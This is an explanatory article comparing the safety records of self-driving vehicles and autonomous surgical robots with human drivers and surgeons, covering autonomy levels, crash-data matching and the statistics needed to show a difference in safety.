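# The safety of self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgical robots compared with human drivers and surgeons

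## What it means to be safer than a human driver or surgeon

A self-driving vehicle is a car, van or truck in which a computer steers, brakes and monitors the road. An autonomous surgical robot carries out part of an operation, such as milling bone or placing stitches, without a surgeon directing each movement. Developers in both fields promise that their machines will hurt fewer people than human drivers and surgeons do. Driverless taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles on public roads, but surgical robots that rely on artificial intelligence have operated mostly on tissue samples and animals, and on very few patients.

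People also use "self-driving" and "robotic surgery" loosely, for machines that do the whole job and for machines that do almost none of it. The safety record of one kind is weak evidence about the safety of the other. Both fields sort machines into levels by how much of the job they do.

### Who drives and who operates

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, based on whether the driver or the system controls steering and speed, watches for hazards and responds to them, and takes over when something fails. From Level 1 to Level 4, the system works only within set conditions, such as certain streets, speeds or weather.

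Surgery borrowed the idea of levels of autonomy from driving. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) classified the 49 surgical robots they found that were cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They put 42 at Level 1 and none above Level 3.

| Level | Driving | Example | Surgery | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human does all the driving | A car whose only aid is emergency braking | The surgeon does everything | Surgery with hand-held instruments |
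| 1 | The system controls steering or speed, but not both | Adaptive cruise control | The robot moves only as the surgeon directs | The da Vinci, which a surgeon operates from a console |
| 2 | The system controls steering and speed while the human watches the road | Ford's BlueCruise | The robot performs a preset action for one task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| 3 | The system does all the driving, but a human must take over on request | A system for slow freeway traffic | The robot draws up a plan for the patient and executes it under a surgeon's eye | TSolution One, which mills bone for joint implants |
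| 4 | The system does all the driving and copes with its own failures | Waymo's driverless taxis | The robot operates with minimal supervision | No cleared robot |
| 5 | The system can drive wherever a typical human could | None yet | No surgeon takes part | No cleared robot |

For driving, the most important distinction is between Level 2 and Level 4. Level 2 is driver assistance. The human may have both hands off the wheel but must keep watching and be ready to act at any moment. At Level 4, the person in the car is a passenger and can sleep, because the system brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something breaks. A crash rate therefore measures the combined performance of human and machine at Level 2 and the performance of the machine at Level 4. Engineers call a machine that does all of the driving an automated driving system.

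An SAE level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the freeway and Level 0 in town. The level describes how the driving is designed to be split between the person and the system, so someone who ignores the road with BlueCruise switched on is still the driver. The scale doesn't measure safety, and a Level 4 system could in principle drive terribly.

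Surgical autonomy levels don't match driving levels. A driver using a Level 3 system may look away from the road, whereas the surgeon using TSolution One watches the cutting tool throughout. For the surgeon, this supervised autonomy is more like driver assistance. Experts also disagree about how to classify surgical robots. Lee and colleagues put AquaBeam at Level 2, but Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, put it at Level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place robotic bone milling and laser eye surgery at Level 4 and regard the heart pacemaker as Level 5 "in all but name". A surgical level therefore means little unless you know who assigned it, and it is more useful to ask who decides what the robot will do and whether anyone watches while it works.

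The da Vinci is a teleoperated surgical robot, meaning the surgeon controls every movement, and most "robotic surgery" is of this type. If patients do better after da Vinci surgery than after open surgery, that is evidence about surgeons using a different tool, not about whether a robot can operate on its own.

### Counts, exposure and baselines

To show that a machine is safer than a person, researchers count the harms, divide by the amount of driving or operating that produced them (the exposure), and compare the result with a human figure (the baseline). In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police, over about 50 million miles. That is about 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human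 rate in the same places.

In surgery the harms are deaths and complications, and the exposure is the number of operations. Patients differ a lot in how sick they are, which can reverse a comparison. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) points out that an expert may have a higher death rate than a beginner because the expert accepts riskier patients. Suppose a beginner operates on 200 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying, and three die. An expert operates on 200 patients who each have a 5% risk, and seven die. The beginner's raw death rate is 1.5% and the expert's is 3.5%. But two deaths were expected among the beginner's patients and ten among the expert's, so the expert did better given the patients' risk. For the same reason, a robot that gets only easy cases will look good, and so will a self-driving car that isn't used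 in snow.

The usual measures of a surgeon's skill don't help much in judging a robot. Nagy and Haidegger note that years of practice have no meaning for a robot, and that how far or how jerkily the instruments move, for example, may reflect skill in a human without reflecting quality in a machine.

The comparison also depends on which human is the baseline. The average human driver is the easiest to calculate, by dividing all the human crashes in a place by all the human miles driven there. But this average includes drunk drivers, drivers who have nodded off and teenagers in their first month with a licence. Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, found an incapacitated driver in 10% of the crashes they studied. If such drivers account for a very small share of the miles, then everyone else crashes at a rate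 nearly 10% below the average. A machine that crashed 5% less often than the average would therefore crash more often than an ordinary sober driver.

Acceptance is also a problem. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, observes that most drivers believe they are better than average, so a car only slightly safer than the average driver may seem to most of them less safe than driving themselves.

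The careful and competent driver is a stricter standard that comes from law. This driver is sober, pays attention, keeps a sensible distance and slows down when the view is poor. Police records don't sort people by how carefully they usually drive, so anyone using this standard has to estimate the driver's crash rate or judge crash by crash whether a careful driver would have avoided it.

A reference driver model represents a human driver with equations. In one example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. If the modelled human takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 13.9 metres before braking and needs another 13.8 to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. A machine that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard stops with four metres to spare. Engineers can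 use such a model to simulate the same emergency thousands of times for human and machine, without waiting for real crashes. However, the model leaves out everything before the emergency. For example, a good driver might have seen a parked van, guessed that someone could be behind it, and already been driving at 35 km/h.

A machine can pass one of these tests and fail another, so the claim that it is "safer than a human" is incomplete unless the speaker says which human.

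### The case for machines

The argument for expecting machines to be safer is simple, and much of it is right. Computers don't drink, get tired or check their phones. In testimony to the US Senate, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, linked the large majority of the 36,560 US road deaths in 2018 to human error, citing impaired, distracted and fatigued drivers. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues think it likely that widespread automation would eliminate the crashes that such drivers cause. They are much less sure that it would eliminate crashes for which no driver is directly responsible.

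In surgery, the comparison puts more weight on consistency. *A systematic review of robotic surgery* cites evidence that automation may standardise technique and reduce complications. Surgeons differ in skill, and the hope is that every copy of a good robot would operate as well as the best surgeons. There is some early support from an animal experiment in 2016, in which a robot called STAR stitched pig intestine more consistently than surgeons did by hand, according to *From the operating room to the cloud*.

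A drawback of consistency is that a flaw in a robot's software is present in every robot that runs it, whereas a surgeon's bad habit is limited to that surgeon.

The larger problem is that the argument assumes automation removes human errors without introducing new ones. For years, one statistic made that assumption seem harmless.

### Where the 94% figure comes from

The claim that human error causes 94% of crashes goes back to *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), a short fact sheet by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It covers 5,470 crashes that investigators visited between July 2005 and December 2007. For each crash, they normally picked one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash happen, which is often the last failure in a chain.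 They assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%. It was unknown in the rest.

The fact sheet warns that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", but the 94% figure has been repeated without that warning. Vice reported that NHTSA's own web page on automated vehicles described their life-saving potential as "rooted in one critical and tragic fact", the 94%. A Maine resident sent the fact sheet to the state legislature to argue against vehicle safety inspections, although the survey's investigators had only looked at the vehicles from the outside and could easily have missed a mechanical fault.

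In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, called the statistic misleading, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB's Homendy Calls DOT's Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. NHTSA removed it within days. In Streetsblog's *'It Ain't 94 Percent'* (2022), Homendy objected to the number partly because it shifts responsibility away from road designers and regulators, and partly because self-driving companies were using it to suggest that their cars would fix the problem.

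Homendy was right about the companies' inference, and not only because of the fact sheet's wording. If a driver takes a bend too fast on a wet road whose wide lanes encourage speeding, the investigator records a driver error, but a better road might also have prevented the crash, and a computer driving at the same speed might have slid off in the same place. When people do all the driving, nearly every chain of events that leads to a crash will end with a person. The survey also didn't measure exposure. It counted the times human drivers failed but not the far more numerous times they noticed a child or ice and avoided a crash, and a machine has to match those successes too.

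The sample is also narrower than "94% of crashes" suggests. *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety* (Mueller, 2022) noted that it covered only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight that led to a tow and a call for an ambulance, so it missed the hours after midnight, when one would expect more drunk and sleepy drivers.

### How much alertness alone would prevent

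Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby used the same survey to estimate how many crashes would be prevented if automated vehicles saw the road better than people and never became incapacitated, but otherwise drove like us. They sorted the drivers' mistakes into five types. Crashes that involved only perception errors, such as a distracted driver not seeing a hazard, made up 23% of the total, and crashes with an incapacitated driver made up another 10%. These vehicles would therefore prevent about a third of the crashes, and two thirds could remain.

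Many of the remaining crashes involved poor planning or decisions (41% of all crashes), poor control of the vehicle (23%) or wrong predictions of what others would do (17%). These categories overlap because a crash can involve several mistakes. Speeding was a factor in 23%. According to IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), preventing crashes like these depends on whether designers put safety ahead of what riders want when the two conflict, such as when a passenger in a hurry would prefer to speed.

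The one-third figure is not a forecast. It is based on the optimistic assumption that every vehicle on the road is self-driving, with perfect sensors and no malfunctions. But it also excludes from the preventable crashes any in which the driver was both distracted and speeding, though a machine that detected the hazard in time might have avoided some of those.

IIHS's own 2026 result for Waymo, 68% fewer crashes per mile, is about twice the reduction predicted in the 2020 study from perception and alertness alone. The two numbers measure different things, since the 2020 figure is a share of fairly serious crashes nationwide and the 2026 figure is based on crash rates in four cities. Still, the most likely explanation is that Waymo's cars also make more cautious decisions than human drivers. This remains an inference because IIHS did not sort the avoided crashes by type of error.

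### Errors that automation adds

Machines do not get drunk or tired, but they make mistakes of their own. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its automated driving system had difficulty identifying her, failed to predict that she would cross its path, and then failed to make the right evasive manoeuvre.

Driver assistance adds another kind of error, which arises from the interaction between driver and machine. NTSB (2026) investigated two crashes from 2024 in which Fords running BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered just before impact. The investigators concluded that the drivers had relied too much on the system, and that Ford's attention monitoring could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. Homendy said at the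 hearing that drivers using such systems are much more likely than others to focus on phones and screens (Spotlight PA, 2026).

Some drivers may even use the technology to drive home drunk, which it was supposed to make harmless. Fortune (2026) quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman as saying that people are plainly buying these systems for that purpose. By contrast, Homendy said that automatic emergency braking, which leaves the human driving and steps in only at the last moment, has proven effective at reducing deaths.

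Similarly, Khanna and colleagues worry that surgeons who mostly watch robots will lose the skills they need when they have to step in, and want them trained to recognise a robot's mistakes and take over. They also argue that a surgical robot's job is harder than a self-driving car's, because anatomy varies and even routine operations can be unpredictable, while roads have markings and fairly predictable traffic.

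Let H be the human crash rate, r the share of human crashes that the machine prevents, and a the rate of new crashes that a human would not have had. The machine's crash rate is then (1 − r)H + a, so it is safer only if a is smaller than rH. If people crash four times per million miles and the machine prevents a third of those crashes, it must add fewer than about 1.3 new ones per million miles to be safer. Human failings such as drink, fatigue and phone use are relevant to r, but nobody can work out a from them, so the net effect has to be measured over miles driven and operations performed.

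## How crashes of human drivers and driverless cars are made comparable

Nobody measures the human crash rate directly, so researchers estimate it from police and highway records that governments keep for other reasons. They then compare the estimate with crash reports that driverless-car companies file under a different rule. Waymo's researchers developed most of the method. They publish it in peer-reviewed journals and use public data, so outsiders can check the calculations, but Waymo's researchers made the choices in the method, and many of those choices change the result.

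### What the two sets of records count

Data on human drivers' crashes come from police reports. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023) used 2022 data from a national sample of reports and a full list of fatal crashes, both from NHTSA, and from state databases for the counties that contain Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The miles people drove are state estimates. Highway departments count traffic on a sample of road segments and multiply the average daily traffic by the length of the road. California estimates the traffic on its smallest roads from fuel consumption, according to *Dynamic Benchmarks* (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024).

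States differ in which crashes enter police records. The reporting threshold is $300 of damage in Arizona and $1,000 in California, while in Pennsylvania a crash is reportable if a vehicle is towed away. California's database also misses an unknown number of crashes that only damaged property, because local police don't have to submit those reports.

The data on driverless crashes come from reports required by NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order. NHTSA issued the order to find safety defects, not to produce statistics. The companies it names must report a crash if the automated driving system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. They must do so even if the driverless car touched nothing, as long as someone alleges that it contributed to the crash, for example by braking suddenly.

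Until June 2025, companies had to report crashes with any property damage. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) now requires them to report a crash that only damages property if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or the crash meets certain other conditions, such as the driverless car being the only vehicle involved. Companies must now report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian or cyclist being struck, sets off an airbag or leads to a tow. A drop in minor crash reports after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new threshold rather than better driving.

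The order does not require companies to report their mileage. On its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page, NHTSA cautions that a company with more crashes may simply have driven more miles. Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which was 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. Without that figure, nobody could calculate its crash rate.

The raw files have other problems. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reduced 3,773 filings to 2,668 distinct crashes on public roads, because companies file updates and sometimes report the same crash twice. Companies also fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "None" for the driver of a driverless car, whereas Cruise, another robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. A search of the 2021–2024 crashes for "None" finds 455 Waymo crashes and one from all the other companies combined.

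The biggest mismatch is in the severity of the reported crashes. Jang used a language model to judge, from the companies' descriptions, whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. The answer was a clear yes for only 19% of the crashes, or 26% with doubtful cases included. Comparing all the driverless reports with police reports of human drivers' crashes would therefore make driverless cars look far worse than they are.

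One way to make the records comparable is to exclude driverless crashes that a person wouldn't have reported, as IIHS did in its 2026 study. Waymo instead focuses on outcomes that both sets of records capture fairly well, such as airbag deployments, and scales up the human figures where it has an estimate of how many crashes are missing. Tow-aways are not a good measure for this, because a driverless car with a damaged sensor may need a tow when a person could have driven the same car home. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was.

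### Crashes and crashed vehicles

The crash rate of a driverless fleet is based on how many of its cars are involved in crashes, so the crash rate for human drivers must also be based on cars. A collision between two human-driven cars has to be counted once for each car, because the miles driven by both cars are in the denominator.

Waymo illustrates the difference between counting crashes and counting crashed cars with two cars that each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that also crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as these drivers, but it looks twice as dangerous if the human figure counts crashes and the driverless figure counts crashed cars.

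Real data give almost the same result. In 2022, US police recorded 5,930,496 crashes involving 10,528,849 vehicles over about 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet with 2.5 crashes per million miles would look about a third worse than human drivers if compared with the first rate, but it is about a quarter better when compared with the second, which is the correct comparison. Scanlon and colleagues list five earlier publications that used the wrong rate and so made human drivers look safer than they are.

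To match the units, Waymo also excludes crashes in which its car made no contact or was waiting in a legal parking space, because police records leave out untouched vehicles and treat parked cars as fixed objects.

### Crashes that nobody reported

After a crash, many human drivers swap phone numbers or drive off, and the police never hear about it. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported. Driverless cars have sensors that record nearly everything, and a company that hides a crash risks a large fine.

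The correction is a single division. If police records contain only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, a recorded rate r corresponds to a true rate of r / (1 − 0.32), which is about 1.47r. For passenger vehicles on ordinary streets nationwide, this raises the injury-crash rate from 1.21 to 1.76 crashed vehicles per million miles. (The plain division gives 1.78. The published figure is slightly lower because Scanlon and colleagues assume that police hear about every fatal crash, and leave those uncorrected.)

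The same correction for unreported crashes multiplies the recorded rate of property-damage crashes by 2.5, but the estimate behind it is much less reliable. Another study, which put cameras and sensors in people's cars, estimated that 84% of these crashes go unreported, which would multiply the rate by more than six. The national rate for crashes of any severity is 8.9 crashed vehicles per million miles with the first estimate and 19.8 with the second. A driverless fleet with a rate of 12 would be about a third worse than human drivers by the first and about 40% better by the second. Any claim about minor crashes that relies on these corrections deserves little trust.

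Among the main outcomes that Waymo reports, only crashes in which anyone is hurt, however slightly, are corrected for underreporting. Airbag deployments are not corrected, because nobody has estimated how many go unreported. Crashes that seriously injure or kill someone are not corrected either. Leaving these two outcomes uncorrected probably favours the human drivers, since police miss some of these crashes too.

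The 32% is a rough national figure that NHTSA estimated from police and insurance records and a telephone survey. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers with this correction, and the reduction would still be about 74% without it.

### Matching the streets

Driverless taxis began on city streets, while human mileage includes long stretches of freeway, where crashes are rarer per mile. Including freeways in the human baseline would make people look safer than they are on the streets where the taxis drive. Scanlon and colleagues therefore excluded freeway crashes and miles, along with those of heavy trucks and motorcycles. In San Francisco, excluding freeways alone raised the human crash rate by 33%. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) has since provided separate freeway rates, but Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to use them yet.

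Streets within a city differ as well. Chen and colleagues divided each county into squares of a little over one square kilometre and worked out the human crash rate in each. They then averaged those rates, weighting each square by the share of Waymo's miles in it:

baseline = (Waymo's share of miles in area 1 × human rate in area 1) + (Waymo's share in area 2 × human rate in area 2) + …

A fair comparison uses the crash rate people would have if they drove in the same mix of places as the driverless cars. Suppose people in a city crash 10 times per million miles downtown and 3 times per million in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their citywide rate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 crashes per million miles. A driverless taxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, because that's where the customers are, so its human baseline is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9. If the fleet crashes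 5 times per million miles, its rate is 14% higher than the citywide rate but 37% lower than the baseline.

The table shows how much each step matters, in police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles for 2022, before any correction for underreporting.

| Human baseline | San Francisco | Phoenix area | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, all roads | 4.24 | 3.91 | 2.63 |
| Passenger vehicles, all roads | 4.39 | 3.93 | 2.81 |
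| Passenger vehicles, no freeways | 5.86 | 4.31 | 3.39 |
| Reweighted to where Waymo drives | 8.08 | 4.91 | about 4.1 |

In San Francisco the human baseline nearly doubles from the top of the table to the bottom. The steps are right in principle, though they might raise suspicion, because Waymo's employees did the work and every step in the table makes people look worse and Waymo look better. The reweighting can also lower the human baseline, as it did when Waymo's San Francisco cars drove mostly in the Sunset, a quieter neighbourhood. In Los Angeles it made almost no difference to the baseline rate of serious-injury crashes.

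The method assumes that Waymo's cars and human drivers use much the same streets within each square. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there could be other differences within a square that the method misses, and that police often record a crash's location imprecisely.

### The RAVE checklist

Researchers who make these choices differently get different answers, and most readers can't tell which study to believe. In January 2024 a group of specialists met in Washington to agree on good practice. The meeting led to the *RAVE checklist* (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), published by Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2025). Four of the fifteen authors worked for Waymo, and the others came from IIHS, universities, insurers and other companies, including Cruise.

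The checklist has fifteen recommendations for people who conduct or judge these studies. It calls for matching the crashes and the miles on both sides, reporting the statistical uncertainty, and stating results as crashes per mile rather than miles per crash, but it doesn't prescribe a data source or a formula. Miles per crash can mislead because an increase of 250,000 miles per crash cuts the crash rate by 25% if it starts from 750,000, but by 50% if it starts from 250,000.

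The most useful recommendation is that researchers test how much any bias they can't remove affects the results, or choose the assumption that makes the driverless car look less safe. So the main question about each remaining gap in the method is whether it favours human drivers or driverless cars.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Comparisons that don't adjust for time of day mostly put Waymo at a disadvantage. State mileage figures are annual averages and don't show when people drive. Chen and colleagues had hourly figures only for San Francisco, from 2016. Waymo did 40% of its driving there during the dangerous hours between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% for drivers in general. Adjusting for this raised the human baseline by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for airbag deployments.

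Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues have since used a new source of mileage data to calculate human crash rates by hour and day (*Do time of day and day of week matter*). Waymo (2026) says that over 127 million miles its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places at the same times, and that 189 of those were between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Matching the hours is fair, but it makes the comparison depend more on drunk and exhausted drivers, many of whom are on the road at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

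Weather probably biases the comparison slightly in Waymo's favour. Its cars stop running in very heavy rain, fog or blowing sand, while the human baseline still includes crashes in those conditions. Chen and colleagues say such weather is uncommon where Waymo operates, and nobody knows how many miles people drive in it, so there is no way to adjust for it. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so the results are not evidence about winter driving in snowy cities such as Boston.

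Reporting also varies by place, so the national 32% may be wrong for any one city. When San Francisco's health department checked hospital records against police files, it found no police report for 39% of the severely injured vehicle occupants, 28% of the pedestrians and 33% of the cyclists. This suggests that the city's human baseline for serious injuries, which is not corrected for underreporting, is too low.

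Injury comparisons favour Waymo partly because a driverless taxi on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car, and that this accounted for about 42% of the gap in how often driverless and human crashes injured someone. Waymo replies that its injury counts include people outside the car, and that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The second point is stronger, because Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%.

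Critics also object to including old cars without modern safety features in the baseline, but this makes little difference. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that driverless cars had 92% fewer injury insurance claims over 25 million miles than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

The objection that drunk drivers make the human average easy to beat is harder to answer. Removing them from the baseline would require knowing their share of crashes and of miles driven, and nobody has a good local figure for the miles.

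The effect can still be bounded. If impaired drivers account for 30% of crashed vehicles, removing them would lower the baseline crash rate by at most 30%, even if they drove no miles at all. A fleet that crashes 80% less than the average driver would then still crash at least 71% less than sober drivers, but a fleet that crashes 20% less than average could crash up to 14% more than sober drivers. Including impaired drivers in the baseline could therefore account for all of a small reduction, but only a little of a very large one.

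Waymo replies that it measures change from the status quo. Researchers judged electronic stability control and automatic emergency braking the same way, by asking whether crashes fell compared with existing traffic, including drunk drivers. That is a sensible question for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis.

The reply is less convincing about which trips robotaxis replace. Some riders would otherwise have driven home from a bar, but others would have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver, and Waymo says no public figures on crashes and miles would allow a comparison with taxi drivers. A comparison with the status quo also doesn't show how well a machine ought to drive. Waymo uses a reference driver model for that before launch.

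## How much driving or operating it takes to show a difference

Even when the human baseline is perfectly matched, a good safety record may be partly luck. In 2025 Americans died on the roads at a rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. A driverless fleet with the same death rate would have a one in three chance of getting through its first 100 million miles without a death, so a perfect record over that distance would be very weak evidence of safety.

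### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose deaths happen at a constant rate of λ per mile, and that a death on one trip makes a death on another neither more nor less likely. The chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − λ. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for a tiny λ is almost exactly e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve for λ:

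e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record over n miles would have less than a 5% chance. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit. The true rate could be far lower, so 3/n is not a best guess. The limit also doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the fleet is safe, because the calculation leaves out anything known about the cars beforehand.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Dividing 2.996 by 0.0000000109 gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. The distance falls to 64 million miles at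 50% confidence, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, and rises to 422 million at 99%.

At the 2025 fatality rate, the requirement is 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the newest rate, 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million. The full-year figure is better to use because the first half of a year can be untypical. In 2025 the rate was 1.05 for the first six months and 1.10 for the whole year. The requirement rises as people drive more safely.

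These rates count deaths. A baseline in crashed vehicles would probably be higher, and the required distance shorter.

The same bound works for surgery, with operations in place of miles. To rule out a complication rate above 0.3%, a robot needs 3/0.003, or about 1,000 consecutive operations without that complication. The operations have to be consecutive because a team that chooses which ones to count can produce a clean record from any robot. The patients also have to resemble the ones the robot will treat later. Eight successes out of eight, as in one laboratory test on gallbladders, rule out only a failure rate above about 31%. (For so few trials 3/n is too rough, and the exact calculation is 1 − 0.05^(1/8).)

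### What one death does to the requirement

Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. That calculation assumes no deaths, but people have died in crashes involving the cars, so it doesn't apply to Waymo.

If one death has occurred, the upper 95% limit on the death rate is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of one death or none. That chance is e^(−λn) × (1 + λn), where λ is the death rate and n is the distance driven. It falls to 5% when λn is 4.74, compared with 3.00 when no deaths have occurred, so the required distance rises by 58%. Similarly, a surgical robot that would need 1,000 operations with no complications would need about 1,580 with one.

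The table continues the calculation with the 2025 rate. The last column is the fleet's own death rate at the point where it passes.

| Deaths on the record | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.10 | Fleet's deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 0 |
| 1 | 431 million | 0.23 |
| 2 | 572 million | 0.35 |
| 5 | 956 million | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.54 billion | 0.65 |

Even after a fleet has had ten deaths, its observed death rate must be about 40% below the human rate to show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers.

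### Why small improvements are so hard to show

Over a distance in which human drivers would be expected to kill ten people, a fleet that is 20% safer would be expected to kill eight, and one that is 80% safer would be expected to kill two. But counts of rare events vary by chance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would record eight or fewer deaths about a third of the time, and two or fewer only about one time in 360. Recording two deaths would therefore be strong evidence that a fleet is safer than human drivers, while recording eight would be very weak evidence.

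Kalra and Paddock give a formula for the distance needed. Let H be the human rate and A the fleet's improvement, so that A is 0.2 for a fleet that is 20% safer. Then

n = (1 − A)/A² × (1.645 + 0.842)²/H

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the risk of declaring the fleet safer when it isn't. The 0.842 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting a 20% improvement in the fatality rate would take more than 11 billion miles, or 518 years of driving by the hundred test cars. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

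Most of the increase in distance comes from the A² in the formula, because halving the improvement roughly quadruples the distance. For an 80% improvement, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low. It relies on an approximation that needs about 30 deaths to be reliable, and such a fleet would average less than one death over that distance. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles, still around a twentieth of the distance for a 20% improvement.

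For surgery, the formula implies that showing a robot had lowered a complication rate from 0.3% to 0.24% would take about 41,000 operations, and more if the surgeons' own rate were uncertain. Showing only that a robot is not worse than surgeons by more than an agreed margin can take far fewer operations.

Reductions in more common harms take less driving to show. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% reduction in injuries, and 65 million for crashes. Their conclusion that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before launch was right about deaths and about small improvements. But a large commercial fleet could still provide a lot of evidence about injuries if its improvement is large. Waymo reports injuries and airbag deployments but no separate result for deaths, because it has too few miles for a significant one. Inferring from its injury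 figures that it also prevents deaths requires assuming that the two fall together, which is plausible but can't be confirmed by counting injuries.

### The interval around a crash rate

Once a fleet has had a fair number of crashes, researchers can calculate both a lower and an upper limit for its crash rate. For example, in their first 71.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 34 crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, or 0.48 per million miles. The human baseline was 1.649 per million miles, so human drivers would have had about 117 such crashes over the same distance. Waymo's rate was 71% lower.

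The count of 34 crashes is partly luck. The Poisson distribution describes how counts vary when events happen independently at a constant rate, and the exact Poisson interval uses it to find the range of expected counts consistent with 34 crashes. If the expected count were 23.5, the lower end, 34 or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. If it were 47.5, the upper end, 34 or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing by the miles driven gives 0.33 to 0.67 crashes per million miles, or 59% to 80% below the human baseline. The whole range is below the human rate, so the difference is statistically significant.

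A few hundred million self-driving miles can be enough for a useful comparison, even though Americans drive trillions of miles every year, because the size of the human sample hardly matters once it is large. As a rough rule, the relative uncertainty in the comparison is the square root of 1/(Waymo's crashes) + 1/(human crashes). The human baseline in the example covers 17.8 billion miles and about 29,000 crashes, so nearly all of the 17% uncertainty comes from Waymo's 34 crashes. With only 100 million human miles, or about 165 crashes, the uncertainty would be about 19%. More human data would make almost no difference, but doubling Waymo's miles would reduce the uncertainty to about 12%.

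A huge human sample doesn't correct for underreporting, however, and the interval doesn't include that error.

The number of miles needed also depends on how large the difference is. Waymo (2026) reported a significant result for Atlanta after only 5.4 million miles because it had 94% fewer airbag crashes than the human baseline. At a human rate of roughly 2.8 per million miles, that means about one crash where human drivers would have had 15. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but a difference that small in a small sample is not good evidence that Waymo is either better or worse than human drivers there.

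### Evidence from before the road test

The figure of 275 million miles is calculated as if nothing were known about the car before it starts driving. In practice, engineers already have evidence from simulations and tests of its backup systems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) takes account of this with a cautious form of Bayesian inference, which updates an assessor's earlier beliefs as evidence comes in. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car's fatality rate is at most a hundredth of the human one. For the rest of the assessor's earlier beliefs, the method uses whatever assumptions make the car look least safe.

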